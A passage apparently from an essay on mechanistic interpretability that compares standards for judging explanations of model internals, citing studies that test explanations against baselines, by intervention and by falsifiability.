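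The essay's main example of progress is a method that explains simple behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. An earlier explanation of a similarly complex behaviour needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. But the new method trains special models that are easier to understand, and nobody has yet shown that it works on existing ones. One reader replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. The reader added that if the goal is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do, then the goal hardly differs from that of the pragmatic approach.

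Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also judge an explanation by how well it fits the model, and they require it to describe causes and be falsifiable. This is compatible with much of what Nanda and colleagues want, since Nanda and colleagues accept making successful predictions about a model as a proxy task for understanding it. The two groups disagree more about whether an accurate explanation has to beat a simple baseline on a practical problem.

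Bhalla and colleagues take a position between the two. They use intervention to test whether an explanation is correct and whether it is useful. If a feature stands for "coffee", increasing it should make the model write about coffee without making the text incoherent. They tested this with ten simple topics on four models, the newest of which was Gemma-2-2B. The logit lens generally did better than SAEs and probes, but prompting did better than all three. By their standard, an explanation can count as correct even when a prompt would be more useful to the user.

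The question in step 1 should therefore determine the yardstick. A company that needs a monitor should compare error rates and costs, and can use a probe without knowing how the model computes the property. A researcher who claims an explanation is true needs a test that a false explanation would fail, even if the explanation has no practical use yet. The essay's substitution test may not be strict enough for NLAs, which can reconstruct an activation well from partly false text. The researcher would also have to make individual true claims false and check that the model's performance gets worse.
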